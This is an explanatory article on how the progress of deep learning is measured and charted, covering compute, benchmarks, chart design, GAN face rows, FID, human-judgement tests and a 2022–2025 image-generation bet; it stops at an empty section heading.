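# Measuring and charting the pace of progress in deep learning

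## What changed after 2012, and what a progress chart can measure

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer tunes the adjustable numbers in a large mathematical function on examples until the outputs are right, so programmers don't have to write out the rules for a task. The idea is decades old, but it came to dominate artificial intelligence research only after 2012, when a deep learning program won a photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. Deep learning programs now generate video, write software and find new results in mathematics. Companies, academics and governments chart the pace of this progress, and their charts often give different impressions of the same years, mostly because they plot different quantities.

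### Neural networks and training

The function is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Researchers call the units neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the incoming connections, adds up the products, applies a simple further step (often replacing a negative total with zero) and sends the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the usual example from image processing, where the early layers pick out edges and basic shapes and the deeper ones combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns to detect edges during training, without anyone programming it to do so.

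Training adjusts the network's parameters, nearly all of which are connection strengths, or weights. The parameters start at random values. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats the procedure many times with further batches. In photograph labelling, the right answer is a label that a person supplied. For a language model, it is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, so the training data can run to trillions of tokens without anybody labelling them.

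Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token: two to run the network forwards (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the corrections to the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of that expert report.

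### From AlexNet to agents

AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest asked programs to sort pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, built to classify 1.2 million images. Within a few years, most of computer vision had switched to neural networks.

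In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that improve by competing, one producing images and the other learning to distinguish them from real photographs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design whose "attention" mechanism weighs which parts of the input matter most for interpreting each word. OpenAI built its GPT series of language models on the transformer, beginning in 2018.

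GPT-3 was an early case of a model that looked disappointing by one measure and startling by another. The independent writer Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, because a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Half a year later, samples, the individual outputs that users drew from the model, had been amazing people for months. Gwern strongly favours building ever larger models and describes the sceptics uncharitably, so this is not a neutral account.

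Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a picture step by step, so they can start with pure noise and produce an image. The version that proved influential appeared in June 2020. According to Gwern, no one had expected diffusion models to become the dominant way of generating images. By 2022 the general public could use them to turn typed descriptions into pictures, and in November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, followed in late 2024. In July 2025, such systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Developers meanwhile built agents, which are models given tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to operate, and left to work through a task with little supervision.

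In November 2026, three companies released new frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, within nine days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a software blog's roundup, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Google offers Carbon for long projects and deep research. Its *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also mentions a preview feature in which one prompt starts a team of agents. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into a single index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported index scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon.

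### Inputs, performance and effects

A chart of deep learning since 2012 can track what went into the models, how they performed on tests, or what effects they had on the world. People easily shift from one of these to another, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

Inputs are compute, data and money. They are convenient to plot because they have natural units and no upper limit, but developers keep many of the figures private, so outsiders have to estimate them. Inputs are also only loosely related to achievement. Gwern attributes the advance of deep learning almost entirely to hardware "and making better use of hardware", and a count of training operations doesn't capture that better use. It also omits the computation that reasoning models perform each time somebody uses them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies as a growing source of recent gains. Developers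 can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability, but a chart that shows only its own modest training run omits the source of that ability.

Performance on tests is closer to what people mean by progress, but it isn't the same as usefulness. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the institute's Vanessa Parli remarked that AI was nearly perfect by most of the benchmarks then in use, while ChatGPT still gave wrong answers in practice. Models have changed a great deal since then, but people still make this complaint. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence and "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". That is one user's opinion, but an index score of 62 can't confirm or refute it.

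Effects are the hardest to chart. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* attempted this with data on the company's own business customers. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active user, against 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Departments whose typical tasks had improved most on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, also tended to increase their share of frontier-model requests fastest, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. OpenAI takes this as a sign that benchmarks may help to forecast usage, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with only 19 data points a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. Request counts also measure how much people use the models, not whether their work gets better or faster.

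Some effects of deep learning don't show up in test scores. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story, the agency and its partners saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the government and the largest technology firms together urged organisations to change their encryption. It would be difficult to choose a vertical axis for a chart of such events.

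### The choices behind a chart

Anyone drawing a progress chart has to choose a unit, which systems to plot, a horizontal axis and a reference line. Each choice can change the apparent pace of progress even if the data stay the same.

The pace of progress a chart shows depends on its unit. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model of November 2026, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, about level with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September. Performance in points changed little, but Astra cost $6.24 per task and Sol cost $1.01, according to Mynavi News, so the price of that level of performance fell by more than four fifths in under three months. A less familiar unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as somebody choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI has proposed tracking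 the perplexity of its base models (models fresh from their main training run on raw data), thezvi reports.

Rescaling can build the answer into the unit. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language and needed some way to compare them. They expressed each new record as a relative improvement,

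r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A),

where R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} the one before it, A the first result on that benchmark and M the best so far. Add up the values of r_i for any benchmark and the sum is always 1. A test on which accuracy went from 50% to 95% and a test on which it went from 94% to 95% therefore show the same total progress. The measure serves to locate bursts in time, which is what Ott and colleagues wanted from it, and cannot be used to compare amounts.

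The most common practice is to plot only the record-holding systems and connect them with a line. Ott and colleagues draw such a line in their examples but add dots for all the other results, many of them well below it. The line can never fall, because its height on any day is the highest score achieved up to that day. A year in which every new model was worse than the last would appear as a flat stretch. So would a year in which researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or in which scores had reached their ceiling, and Ott and colleagues warn that the curve alone does not show which of these happened.

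A record line can also rise through luck alone. Suppose a test has 100 questions and every model that takes it has exactly a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Scores will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. The record will average about 58 after ten models and 62 or 63 after a hundred, even though no model is better than another. The effect is smaller on larger tests and cannot account for gains as large as those since 2012, but it is a reason to distrust small steps near the end of a line.

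If Fable 5.2 set a record at 65 on 9 November, a record line dated by release also leaves out two other November releases, Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, though each maker presented its model as its best. Carbon might get a step if the chart dated models by the day their scores became known. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described Fable 5.2 as moving past Carbon, even though Fable 5.2 was released first.

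The horizontal axis is usually the date, but sometimes training compute. A chart by date combines the effects of larger budgets and better methods. A chart by compute shows the score reached with a given amount of arithmetic, but not how soon anyone will spend the money to use that much. Suppose a score rises by b points with each doubling of compute, and compute doubles every T days. Plotted by date, the score rises in a straight line at b/T points a day. If budgets then stop growing, the line by date goes flat, while the relation between score and compute stays the same.

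A reference line shows the reader what counts as a high or low score, and the ends of the scale often do this poorly. Ott and colleagues point out that blind guessing earns 50% on a test with two equally common answers, so the floor is 50% rather than zero. Wrong labels in the test can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. The human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people, attracts the most attention. On a test of questions about pictures, Stanford HAI reported about 80% for humans and 84.3% for the best model of 2022, which surpassed the human baseline but still got nearly one answer in six wrong.

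### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences. If a linear chart of training compute were 30 centimetres high, with 10^26 FLOP at the top, GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, would sit about one millimetre above the bottom, and everything before it would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. GPT-3 would then sit two and a half of these tenfold steps below the top.

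Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same growth makes a curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. The growth rate is constant throughout, but people tend to read the bend as the moment when something changed. If the top of the chart is the latest value, the curve passes half height exactly one doubling time before the end, so on a chart drawn two years later the bend will be two years further to the right. A drawback of the logarithmic axis is that a tenfold rise takes up the same height anywhere on it, even when a later rise cost a thousand times as much as an earlier one. It also suits only quantities with room to multiply, unlike a test score of 60%, which cannot double.

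The slope of the straight line gives the doubling time. If a quantity starts at Q and doubles every T days, then after t days it is Q × 2^(t/T), and putting t = 365 gives the growth over a year:

yearly factor = 2^(365/T).

Modest differences in the doubling time T lead to large differences in projected growth. If T is 207 days, the exponent is about 1.76 and the yearly growth factor about 3.4. This is close to the pace the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites for the complexity of software tasks that agents can complete, which doubles roughly every seven months. If T is 89 days, the exponent is 4.1 and the factor about 17, or five times as much growth in a year. Over two years, the factor is nearly 300, compared with less than 12 for the longer doubling time.

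Rearranged, the formula gives a doubling time from any two measurements. If a quantity grows by a factor F over D days, its doubling time is T = D × ln 2 / ln F. OpenAI's requests rose 3.5-fold over 216 days, which gives a doubling time of about 120 days, or growth of a little more than eightfold a year. This result may well be useless, because the company released three families of models around that period and the rise could have come in jumps. A doubling time describes the growth only if the points in between lie near a straight line on the logarithmic axis.

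## Rows of generated images and video

The simplest way to show progress is to put sample outputs of successive models side by side. The best-known example is a row of five portraits that Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks (GANs), posted on Twitter on 15 January 2019. Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the caption, "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation", and the links to five papers, one for each face. The first face is small, grey and smudged, and the last could pass for a photograph. *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), a blog post named after the GAN paper it reviews, says that such rows "really bring home how fast things are improving". However, it is much harder to judge the rate of improvement from the faces than to see that they improved.

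### How a GAN learns to draw faces

Of the two competing networks in a GAN, the generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator D tries to raise and the generator G tries to lower:

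E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a real image, z a latent code, G(z) the image made from it, and E an average over many examples. Training alternates between a step for the discriminator and a step for the generator. Early on, the discriminator rejects the crude images with near certainty, so the second term hardly responds to changes in the generator. In practice, the generator is therefore trained to increase log D(G(z)) instead.

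For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives the answer

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) is how common the image x is among real images and p_g(x) how common it is among generated ones. If an image is three times as common among the real ones, the right answer is 0.75. Once the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the answer is 1/2 for every image, and the quantity above settles at −log 4, or about −1.39.

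None of these numbers gives a scale for comparing one GAN with another. A discriminator's output may hover around 1/2 because the generator is excellent or because the discriminator is bad. A GAN also assigns no probability to a given picture, so it has no equivalent of a language model's perplexity. The only number available for comparison was an indirect estimate of likelihood, which Goodfellow and colleagues made by smoothing over generated samples. On faces, their GAN, the first model in the row, scored no better than an earlier stacked contractive autoencoder, with 2057 against 2110 and standard errors of 26 and 50. They cautioned that the estimate was noisy and performed poorly on high-dimensional data such as images.

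### The five papers behind the row

| Model | Paper posted | Training faces | Output in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | June 2014 | Toronto Face Database | small, grey |
| DCGAN | November 2015 | about 350,000 crops from web searches | 64 × 64 (the size given for its bedrooms) |
| CoGAN | June 2016 | CelebA, photographs of celebrities | 128 × 128 |
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | CelebA-HQ, 30,000 photographs | 1024 × 1024 |
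| StyleGAN | December 2018 | FFHQ, 70,000 photographs | 1024 × 1024 |

DCGAN used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Earlier attempts to build GANs this way had failed, but Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found design rules that kept training stable. To build their own dataset, they searched the web for the names of 10,000 people, collected three million pictures, and kept the faces that a detection program found at high enough resolution.

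In the third paper, *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu and Tuzel (2016) aimed instead to make a pair of GANs draw the same face with and without an attribute, such as blond hair, a smile or glasses. The two generators shared their early layers, which determine the picture's broad content, but had separate last layers. Liu and Tuzel scored the method on handwritten digits, by checking how often the pixels of paired images agreed. They did not try to measure the year's progress or claim to have drawn the most realistic faces of 2016. The row is therefore not a series of records, and the modest step from the second face to the third doesn't show that progress was slow that year.

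Progressive GAN is responsible for the jump in sharpness. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, began training at 4 × 4 pixels and added layers for finer and finer detail, so the networks learned the general shape of a face before the skin and hair. At full resolution, this method got through 6.4 million training images in 96 hours, and they estimated that the ordinary method would have needed about 520. They also had to make a new dataset, because nearly all the public ones in use had resolutions of 480 pixels or below. A model trained on blurry photographs learns to produce blurry images, as they observed in their own results on the older celebrity pictures. Some of the improvement between the third and fourth faces therefore comes from sharper training photographs.

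The last step did not increase the resolution. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed how the latent code enters the generator. In StyleGAN, a small extra network first converts the code into "styles", which adjust the image separately at each scale, from pose and face shape down to colouring. Added random noise determines details such as the placement of single hairs. The paper also introduced another new dataset, with more variety in age, ethnicity and background.

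Training compute also rose over the row. Liu and Tuzel trained for 25,000 steps of 128 images, or 3.2 million images at most 128 pixels wide. StyleGAN's training processed 25 million images, and its final images had 64 times as many pixels. On eight V100 graphics processors, Progressive GAN took four days to train (32 processor-days) and StyleGAN about a week (56). Method, data, resolution and compute all changed over the row, sometimes all at once, so readers can't tell from the faces how much each contributed.

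### Extending the row

Goodfellow posted a companion row for class-conditional GANs, in which a single network generates many kinds of object and takes the name of the kind as input along with random numbers. BigGAN is the best-known model of this type. OpenAI's DALL-E, announced in January 2021, accepted a written description instead of a name. Diffusion models then displaced GANs. In an interview, Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow attributes this to the complexity of training one network inside the training of another, which the later methods avoided.

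BigGAN and text-to-image models have harder tasks than face GANs. A face GAN can produce any face, but BigGAN has to produce a lemon when the input is "lemon", and a text-to-image model has to produce whatever the sentence describes, so whether their images match the request has to be judged separately. Adding a 2022 diffusion image to the right of the StyleGAN face means the row no longer follows one task.

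Video went through a similar sequence a few years later. In 2019 DVD-GAN, a DeepMind system, generated clips lasting a couple of seconds at most, in which moving figures tended to smear. In March 2023 a Reddit user posted a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, made with a text-to-video model called ModelScope. Smith's face changes shape from shot to shot, and the pasta moves in physically impossible ways. People now use the scene as an informal test when a company releases a new video model. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, produced a version with sound in which Smith is recognisable and his face stays steady, but the spaghetti makes a crunching noise as he eats it.

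### What a viewer cannot learn from the row

A row of generated faces from 2014 to 2018 is good evidence of progress on faces, but weaker evidence of progress on images in general, because portraits are a narrow subject. Researchers narrowed it further by using software to align and crop every FFHQ photograph, so the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place and the network doesn't have to learn where to put them. "Progressive Growing of GANs" suggested that convincing realism might be within reach for its celebrity portraits, but said that its models in general still had trouble with such things as which objects should be straight.

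The viewer also doesn't know how many images somebody threw away. Goodfellow and colleagues described the samples in their 2014 paper as fair random draws. The main figure of 1024-pixel faces in the progressive GAN paper shows "selected" images, with a larger set in an appendix. Goodfellow didn't explain in the tweet's caption how he picked the five faces. Selection can hide very large differences between models. If only one in twenty of a model's outputs looks convincing, the chance of finding at least one convincing image among 100 draws is still 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. That image may look just as good as the best one from a model that succeeds nineteen times in twenty.

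The truncation trick can make a model look better than it is, even in a row of randomly drawn images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), the BigGAN paper, describes the method. During training, the generator makes each image from a code, a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. To generate images for display, the user sets a threshold, and the program redraws any number whose magnitude exceeds it. This removes extreme codes, which were rare in training and which the generator handles badly. Individual images improve, but the set becomes more uniform. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), a survey, reprints BigGAN's demonstration at thresholds of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.04. At a threshold of 2, the program redraws fewer than 5% of the numbers. At 0.04, it rejects about 97% of first draws, so every code is close to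 zero and images of the same class look nearly alike.

StyleGAN has its own version, which pulls each code towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Here w is the converted latent code, w̄ is its average over many draws, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and with ψ = 0 the generator draws the same average face every time. The sheet of "uncurated" faces in the StyleGAN paper uses ψ = 0.7 for the coarse layers, so each code lies 30% closer to the average there. Karras and colleagues disclosed this and computed all the paper's quality scores without truncation, so the pictures and the scores come from the model at different settings.

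Even if the images are sampled honestly, the row can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, because it has no unit of quality. A viewer can only put the five faces in order. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would fit that order and mean steady progress, but so would 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would mean it was speeding up, or 1, 5, 7, 8 and 8.5, which would mean it was slowing down. The even spacing of the faces also wrongly suggests that the papers came out at equal intervals, when the gaps were about 17, 7, 16 and 14 months.

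### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers knew they needed a numerical measure. Odena wrote in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) that image models were improving almost too quickly to keep up with, while people still disagreed widely about how to evaluate them. The most common measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017).

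To compute it, a researcher runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones (typically 50,000 each) through Inception-v3, a network that somebody has already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One of its last layers describes each image with 2,048 numbers, or features. The researcher then summarises each set by the mean of its features, μ, and by their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

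FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and two sets with identical means and covariances score 0.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and a generator's images have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3. The generator's FID is 1² + 0² = 1. If truncating the latent codes moves the generated images to a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical generated image is closer to a typical real one, but the FID rises to 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5 because the generated images are too much alike. FID therefore gives some protection against truncation. Brock and colleagues found that as they lowered BigGAN's truncation threshold, FID first improved a little and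 then got sharply worse, while the older Inception Score, which doesn't penalise sameness within a class, kept improving.

FID gives the row a vertical axis, though not a very good one. It is a squared distance, so a generator whose mean is off by 2 scores 4 and one whose mean is off by 1 scores 1. The second would look four times as good on a chart of FID, but only twice as good on a chart of its square root. Values also aren't comparable between subjects. The StyleGAN design got 2.65 on bedrooms and 8.53 on cats, and Karras and colleagues noticed that the worst faults in many of the bedroom pictures were compression marks copied from the training photographs. Copying these marks improves a model's FID because it brings the output closer to the real set. They also reported the lowest value reached at any point in training, which is a mild form of picking the best sample.

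Within one dataset, FID can separate sources of improvement that a reader can't tell apart by looking at images such as the last two faces in Goodfellow's row. On FFHQ, Karras and colleagues started from progressive GAN, which scored 8.04. Longer training and better settings lowered the score to 5.25, and the new design for which the paper became famous, with its accompanying changes, lowered it to 4.40. More than three quarters of the fall (2.79 of 3.64 points) therefore came from tuning and extra training.

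A different automatic measure might have shown no progress at all. The progressive GAN paper compares an earlier training method with the final one on 128-pixel celebrity faces. The MS-SSIM score, which measures how similar the generated images are to one another, barely changed, going from 0.2854 to 0.2828. Another measure, which compares small patches of generated and real images, showed the distance between them falling from 9.28 to 2.96. The pictures had plainly improved, and MS-SSIM did not capture the improvement. Someone had to look at the pictures to know which measure was right, which is a reason to use human judgments.

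### HYPE, a test with human judges

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to turn human judgement into a repeatable measurement. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and admitted only those who got at least 65% right on both real and generated images in a trial round. Thirty workers judged each model and earned two cents for every correct answer.

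The timed test borrows a method from the study of perception. A worker sees an image, at first for half a second, followed by four noise patterns that wipe out any after-image, and then says whether the image was real. The exposure gets shorter after a run of correct answers and longer after mistakes, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. It settles around the length at which the worker is right about 75% of the time. People need to look longer when the generator is better. On celebrity faces of 64 × 64 pixels, they needed 439 milliseconds for StyleGAN with truncation and 364 for progressive GAN. Two other GANs, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, both scored the minimum of 100 milliseconds, so the test couldn't separate them.

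In the untimed test, each worker looks at 50 real and 50 generated images for as long as they like, and the score is the share they get wrong. A score of 50% means the workers did no better than chance. The test ranked the face models in the same order as the timed test, and cost about $60 per model instead of $360.

| Model and subject | Judged wrongly | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated, celebrity faces at 64 px | 50.7% | 131.7 |
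| Progressive GAN, same faces | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN, same faces | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP, same faces | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, truncated, FFHQ faces at 1024 px | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated, FFHQ faces | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BigGAN, not truncated, libraries | 22.9% | 78.5 |
| BigGAN, not truncated, baseball players | 2.2% | 76.7 |

These scores measure several effects that the row of faces leaves out. Truncation raised StyleGAN's score on the large faces from 19.0% to 27.6% with no change to the model. The choice of subject also made a large difference. People were wrong 22.9% of the time on BigGAN's libraries, but only about 7% of the time on its French horns and slightly less on its baseball players, which fooled hardly anyone. A 2019 row of baseball players would have given the public a very different idea of the state of the art.

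The table also shows that FID and human judgement can disagree. BigGAN's libraries and baseball players have almost the same FID, yet people got the libraries wrong ten times as often. Across the six face results, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that FID was not highly correlated with human judgement. Six results are weak evidence for that, and one of them largely accounts for the low correlation. The truncated StyleGAN model on small faces has the best human score but a very bad FID of 131.7. Without it, the correlation is −0.8, which is strong agreement. The face data therefore support a narrower claim, that FID can be badly wrong for particular models, including truncated ones.

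Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared human ratings with 17 automatic measures over a wide range of models and subjects. People rated the diffusion models' images the most realistic, but FID and other common measures did not reflect those ratings. Stein and colleagues traced the fault to the network that supplies the image features. The features a network learns depend strongly on its training, and Inception-v3, which FID uses, was trained to classify ImageNet images. They recommend replacing it with DINOv2, which was trained without labels. A chart of FID across the years when diffusion models took over from GANs would therefore tend to understate the improvement, and redrawing it with DINOv2 features would require generating the old models' images again.

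### The perceptual ceiling

A test of whether people can tell real images from generated ones can't measure further improvement once people are guessing. The top StyleGAN result above had already reached that point, and Zhou and colleagues' measurements during training show scores approaching it. People got 29.5% wrong after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), 45.9% after 9,000 and 50.3% after 25,000. The error rate rose 16 points over the first 5,000 extra epochs and four points over the next 16,000. These scores can't distinguish a model that had nearly stopped improving from one that was still improving in ways people couldn't see at 64 pixels.

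Sampling error hides some progress even before scores reach the ceiling. If 30 people each judge 100 images, they make 3,000 judgements, and a score near 50% has a standard error of at least 0.9 percentage points. Two models would have to differ by about 2.5 points before the test could reliably separate them.

Large portraits reached the same point a few years later. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested faces from StyleGAN2, the successor to the last model in Goodfellow's row. The 315 participants classified 48.2% of faces correctly, slightly worse than chance. A second group, who first learned what faults to look for and got feedback after each answer, classified 59% correctly, which suggests that the point at which people can no longer tell real from synthetic faces also depends on the viewer. The study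 excluded synthetic faces with obvious faults, so it tested only StyleGAN2's better output.

People can still detect some more recent generated images at rates better than chance. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits of people and worst on landscapes. The result doesn't show that generators have got worse since 2022, when the figure was 48.2%, because the quiz mixed many subjects and several kinds of generator, and its players weren't a controlled sample. Goodfellow said in 2025 that fakes could be good enough to make it "really hard to tell".

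For each generated image to pass as real on its own is a weaker condition than the one in GAN theory, which requires the whole range of generated images to match the range of real ones. A generator that produced the same perfect face every time would fool anyone who saw it once. Zhou and colleagues treated measuring variety as outside the scope of their paper and suggested that an automatic measure could cover it.

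Testers can restore some room to measure improvement by making the task harder, with larger pictures, more difficult subjects or longer clips. Truncated StyleGAN scored 50.7% on small celebrity faces and only 27.6% on large faces from FFHQ, though the two tests used different photographs as well as different sizes. Each harder test starts a new scale, so these scores can't be plotted as successive points on the same line.

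## Repeated prompts and sample transcripts

A tester can keep the task constant by giving every new model the same prompt. Counting how many outputs match the request is more informative than an impression of quality. The count still depends on the number of outputs, the strictness of the judging and the wording of the prompt.

### The image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to work out a description's meaning from its parts and how they fit together. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary progress to fix the problem. A reader who posts as Vitor thought a fix would require an internal model of the world,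 and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general AI.

They bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on Alexander's blog, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, would draw ten images for each of five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
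- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

A scene passed if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three scenes to pass. Over the next three years, he judged some of the tests himself, and Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI outputs, judged others.

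| Date of test | Generator | Scenes passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The two judgements of September 2022 concern the same pictures. Alexander persuaded someone at Google to run his prompts on Imagen, with robots in place of people because Imagen did not generate people. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as passes. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had ten of his workers rate each image. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture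 because some thought the supposed bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the balls were more orange than red.

Chen also asked workers to look at the images and guess the prompts. None of the guesses he published mentioned lipstick, a factory or a farmer. This test is harder for the generator because people who already know the prompt look for the bell and are inclined to find it. Chen concluded that the bet should stay open, although he expected future models to meet its terms soon, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

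In another comparison, 20 raters saw pictures from Imagen and DALL-E without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred Imagen on three scenes and DALL-E on two. Imagen's lead was much smaller than in Alexander's scoring, which gave Imagen three and DALL-E zero.

In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer generators with five raters. Midjourney failed on all 50 images, while DALL-E 3 passed the cat and farmer prompts. Forecasters had expected better results. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90% that a model would win to Chen's satisfaction by the end of 2023, and Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen's raters would be as well as how good the models would get.

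Alexander's count of three for Imagen 3 would have won the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen for a second opinion, and a second opinion had overturned his previous count of three. In the last test, GPT-4o got all five scenes right, each on the first try. Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as arbiter, agreed that Alexander had won and counted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

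The dates in the table show when somebody ran the prompts, which may be well after the model existed. Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month before the bet began. Alexander's post gives the winning generator's release date as May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. The programmer Simon Willison recalled in a blog post of the same name (2025) that OpenAI had announced GPT-4o in May 2024 and then took more than ten months to make its image generation available.

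### The arithmetic of ten tries

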